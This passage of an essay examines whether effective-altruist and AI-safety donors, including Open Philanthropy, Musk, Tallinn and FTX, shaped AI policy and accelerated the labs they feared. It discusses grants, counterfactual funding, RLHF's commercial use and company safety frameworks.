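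The word "covert" doesn't fit well with Open Philanthropy's practice of publishing its grants. Its list includes, for example, a $2.5 million gift to the RAND Corporation, part of which RAND's president used for technology policy training. Still, someone meeting a congressional aide would not necessarily know to check that list.

The sums were large for a small policy community. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that the Horizon Institute, which placed fellows in government offices, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The newspaper's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost its entire funding.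 When Ben Buchanan moved from the centre to a government post, Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his time in office, though Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the expertise that made him a candidate.

Donors pay fellows' salaries, so offices can take them on for free, and this means donors can affect who is there when an official wants advice. It is much harder to show that the advice changed a policy. For example, effective altruists tended to favour limits on exports of advanced chips to China, but so did national security hawks, who would have done so without Open Philanthropy. Altman disputed one of the arguments for the controls, saying that American firms were not short of high-end chips. His disagreement counts against the suspicion that the donors' network simply lobbied for the AI companies it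 had ties to.

### The donors' defence

The donors can point out that they funded competing approaches. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite its own advisers' doubts, and it also funded Russell's very different work at Berkeley. In 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI risk. But Open Philanthropy chose the judges, and someone who thinks the whole subject is a distraction is unlikely to enter such a contest.

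They can also argue that nobody else was funding the work. This is largely true of the early years, but it also meant that no other funder could correct their choices. Fairness research had different funders, including Amazon, which joined the NSF in a $20 million programme. Money from safety donors and from companies may have unintentionally kept the safety and fairness research communities apart.

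The best defence is that a funding tie doesn't show that the money changed a researcher's conclusions. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so a researcher may hold the same views before and after a grant. The tobacco case limits this defence, because a funder can change what the public hears without changing anyone's views, by helping sincere researchers who already agree with it publish more.

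Researchers could get better evidence by matching AI safety papers with grant lists, though this would not show whether the money or the opinion came first. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) took a similar approach, using open data to trace the industry ties of authors, reviewers and editors of papers in top journals. Half of the papers had disclosable ties to industry, most of them undisclosed, and papers with ties tended to avoid studying the effects of platform-wide features.

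To find out whether the money steered the research, researchers would need to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and follow their topics and conclusions for several years. The panel in the 2015 competition ranked its proposals, so the records may exist. The collapse of FTX offers another test, because grantees lost their money for reasons unrelated to their work. If those who found a new funder soon changed their subject to suit it, donors were steering the research.

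### The payments and the guesses

The charge that safety donors helped to build the companies they feared rests on a chain of events. The payments are well documented, but their effects are matters of inference:

| Link | Payment | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010–2014 | Thiel, Tallinn and Musk invested | DeepMind would have started much later, or failed, without them |
| OpenAI's founding, 2015–2017 | Musk gave $38 million, by his own count | His money and fame made a rival to Google possible |
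| OpenAI's growth, from 2017 | Open Philanthropy granted $30 million | The grant made OpenAI a respectable employer for people worried about AI |
| Anthropic, 2021–2022 | Tallinn led a $124 million investment round, and the FTX team led one of $580 million | A third competitor made the others hurry |

Rivalry probably sped up AI development more than the money itself did. Altman wanted someone other than Google to reach AGI first, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Each company gave the next group a reason to think they could do better. According to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby writes that AI companies had less reason to go slowly once the public had embraced ChatGPT, and that Hassabis told him a few months later, "This is wartime".

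Safety research may also have sped up AI development directly. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. They meant it as a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which made the model better behaved and also much easier to sell. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good, but few people in 2017 could have predicted this use.

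### Would other money have come?

DeepMind relied on Thiel for most of its first money in 2010. But by late 2013 Facebook was offering more than Google to buy the company, so without Thiel, another investor would probably have turned up within about three years, if the founders had been willing to wait. Google would have continued with its own AI group in the meantime, so the field would have been delayed less than DeepMind.

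Musk's donations to OpenAI were harder to replace, since by his account they made up most of its early cash. Without him, the founders might have raised too little to compete with Google for staff. Of all the payments in the chain, his donations are the most likely to have made a difference.

The money itself was the less important part of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. At its 2018 fundraising rate, OpenAI would have needed about seven months to raise the same amount. Seven months is a generous estimate of the delay without the grant, because Hoffman and then Microsoft were willing to pay.

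The research behind OpenAI's success was cheap at first. Transformer notes that training a language model once took only a handful of graphics processors, and that a university could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. This suggests that somebody else would soon have made it. Still, OpenAI ran the experiment when universities could also have afforded it, so affordable equipment clearly wasn't enough.

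Anthropic's founders had helped build OpenAI's largest models, and they were raising money when investors were eager to back technology companies, so they could very likely have found ordinary venture capital within months. Those investors might have been less willing to accept a trust that could one day choose most of the board. In that case, the safety donors' money had more effect on who had power over Anthropic than on when the company started.

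Effective altruists who worked at OpenAI may have sped up AI development more than Open Philanthropy's grant did. In an online debate about the grant, one of its defenders guessed that staff with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the money's effect was tiny by comparison. The same person did not think the grant was the reason most of them worked there. If this is right, the criticism applies more to the movement's career advice, and to the forums Ahmed and co-authors studied, than to the grant.

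The conclusions in this debate also depended heavily on invented numbers. The defender thought that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would easily justify making the race 0.001% faster, but suspected that the true speed-up was far larger. A critic thought that a 0.1% speed-up would probably do more harm than the extra focus did good, but admitted that a decent argument could reverse this opinion.

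### What the founders and their staff changed

Defenders of the donors argue that powerful AI was coming anyway and that it was better to have people worried about it among its builders. Their best evidence is the companies' safety frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy promising stronger safeguards as its models reached specified levels of dangerous ability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. Even *Whose Safety?*, which criticizes these frameworks, traces them to the safety community's ideas.

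The companies also do a great deal of safety research. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the six universities. A company whose founders had no interest in safety might have published much less, though it would still have needed to make its products reliable.

Other changes did not last. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for work on controlling superhuman AI, over four years. Supporters of Open Philanthropy's grant took this as proof that the grant had worked. But if OpenAI's computing power grew 4.2-fold each year, roughly the trend for training large models, the promised amount would be less than a thousandth of what the company would have in 2027. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's two leaders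 resigned.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. Dario Amodei said in 2022 that the company needed models close to the best in order to study their dangers, but shouldn't race ahead or build larger models than its competitors. It had a chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back, at a commercial cost. Yet if Mallaby is right, the rumour of a release was enough to make OpenAI hurry. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and it is difficult to compete at that scale without speeding up other developers.

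Company records could settle part of the argument. The emails from Musk's lawsuit show what OpenAI's founders feared and how badly they needed money. Similar records from the early years of DeepMind and Anthropic would show which other investors made offers and how many months each company could have lasted without the safety donors. Interviews with early employees could show how many would otherwise have gone to Google or stayed out of AI. To judge the founders' influence on safety, researchers would need internal accounts of releases that staff delayed or changed, and of what competitors did in the meantime.

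One could estimate the effect on the whole field by comparing when separate groups reached the same result. If a team at Google was six months away from developing a technique that OpenAI published first, the donors' money brought that technique forward by six months at most.
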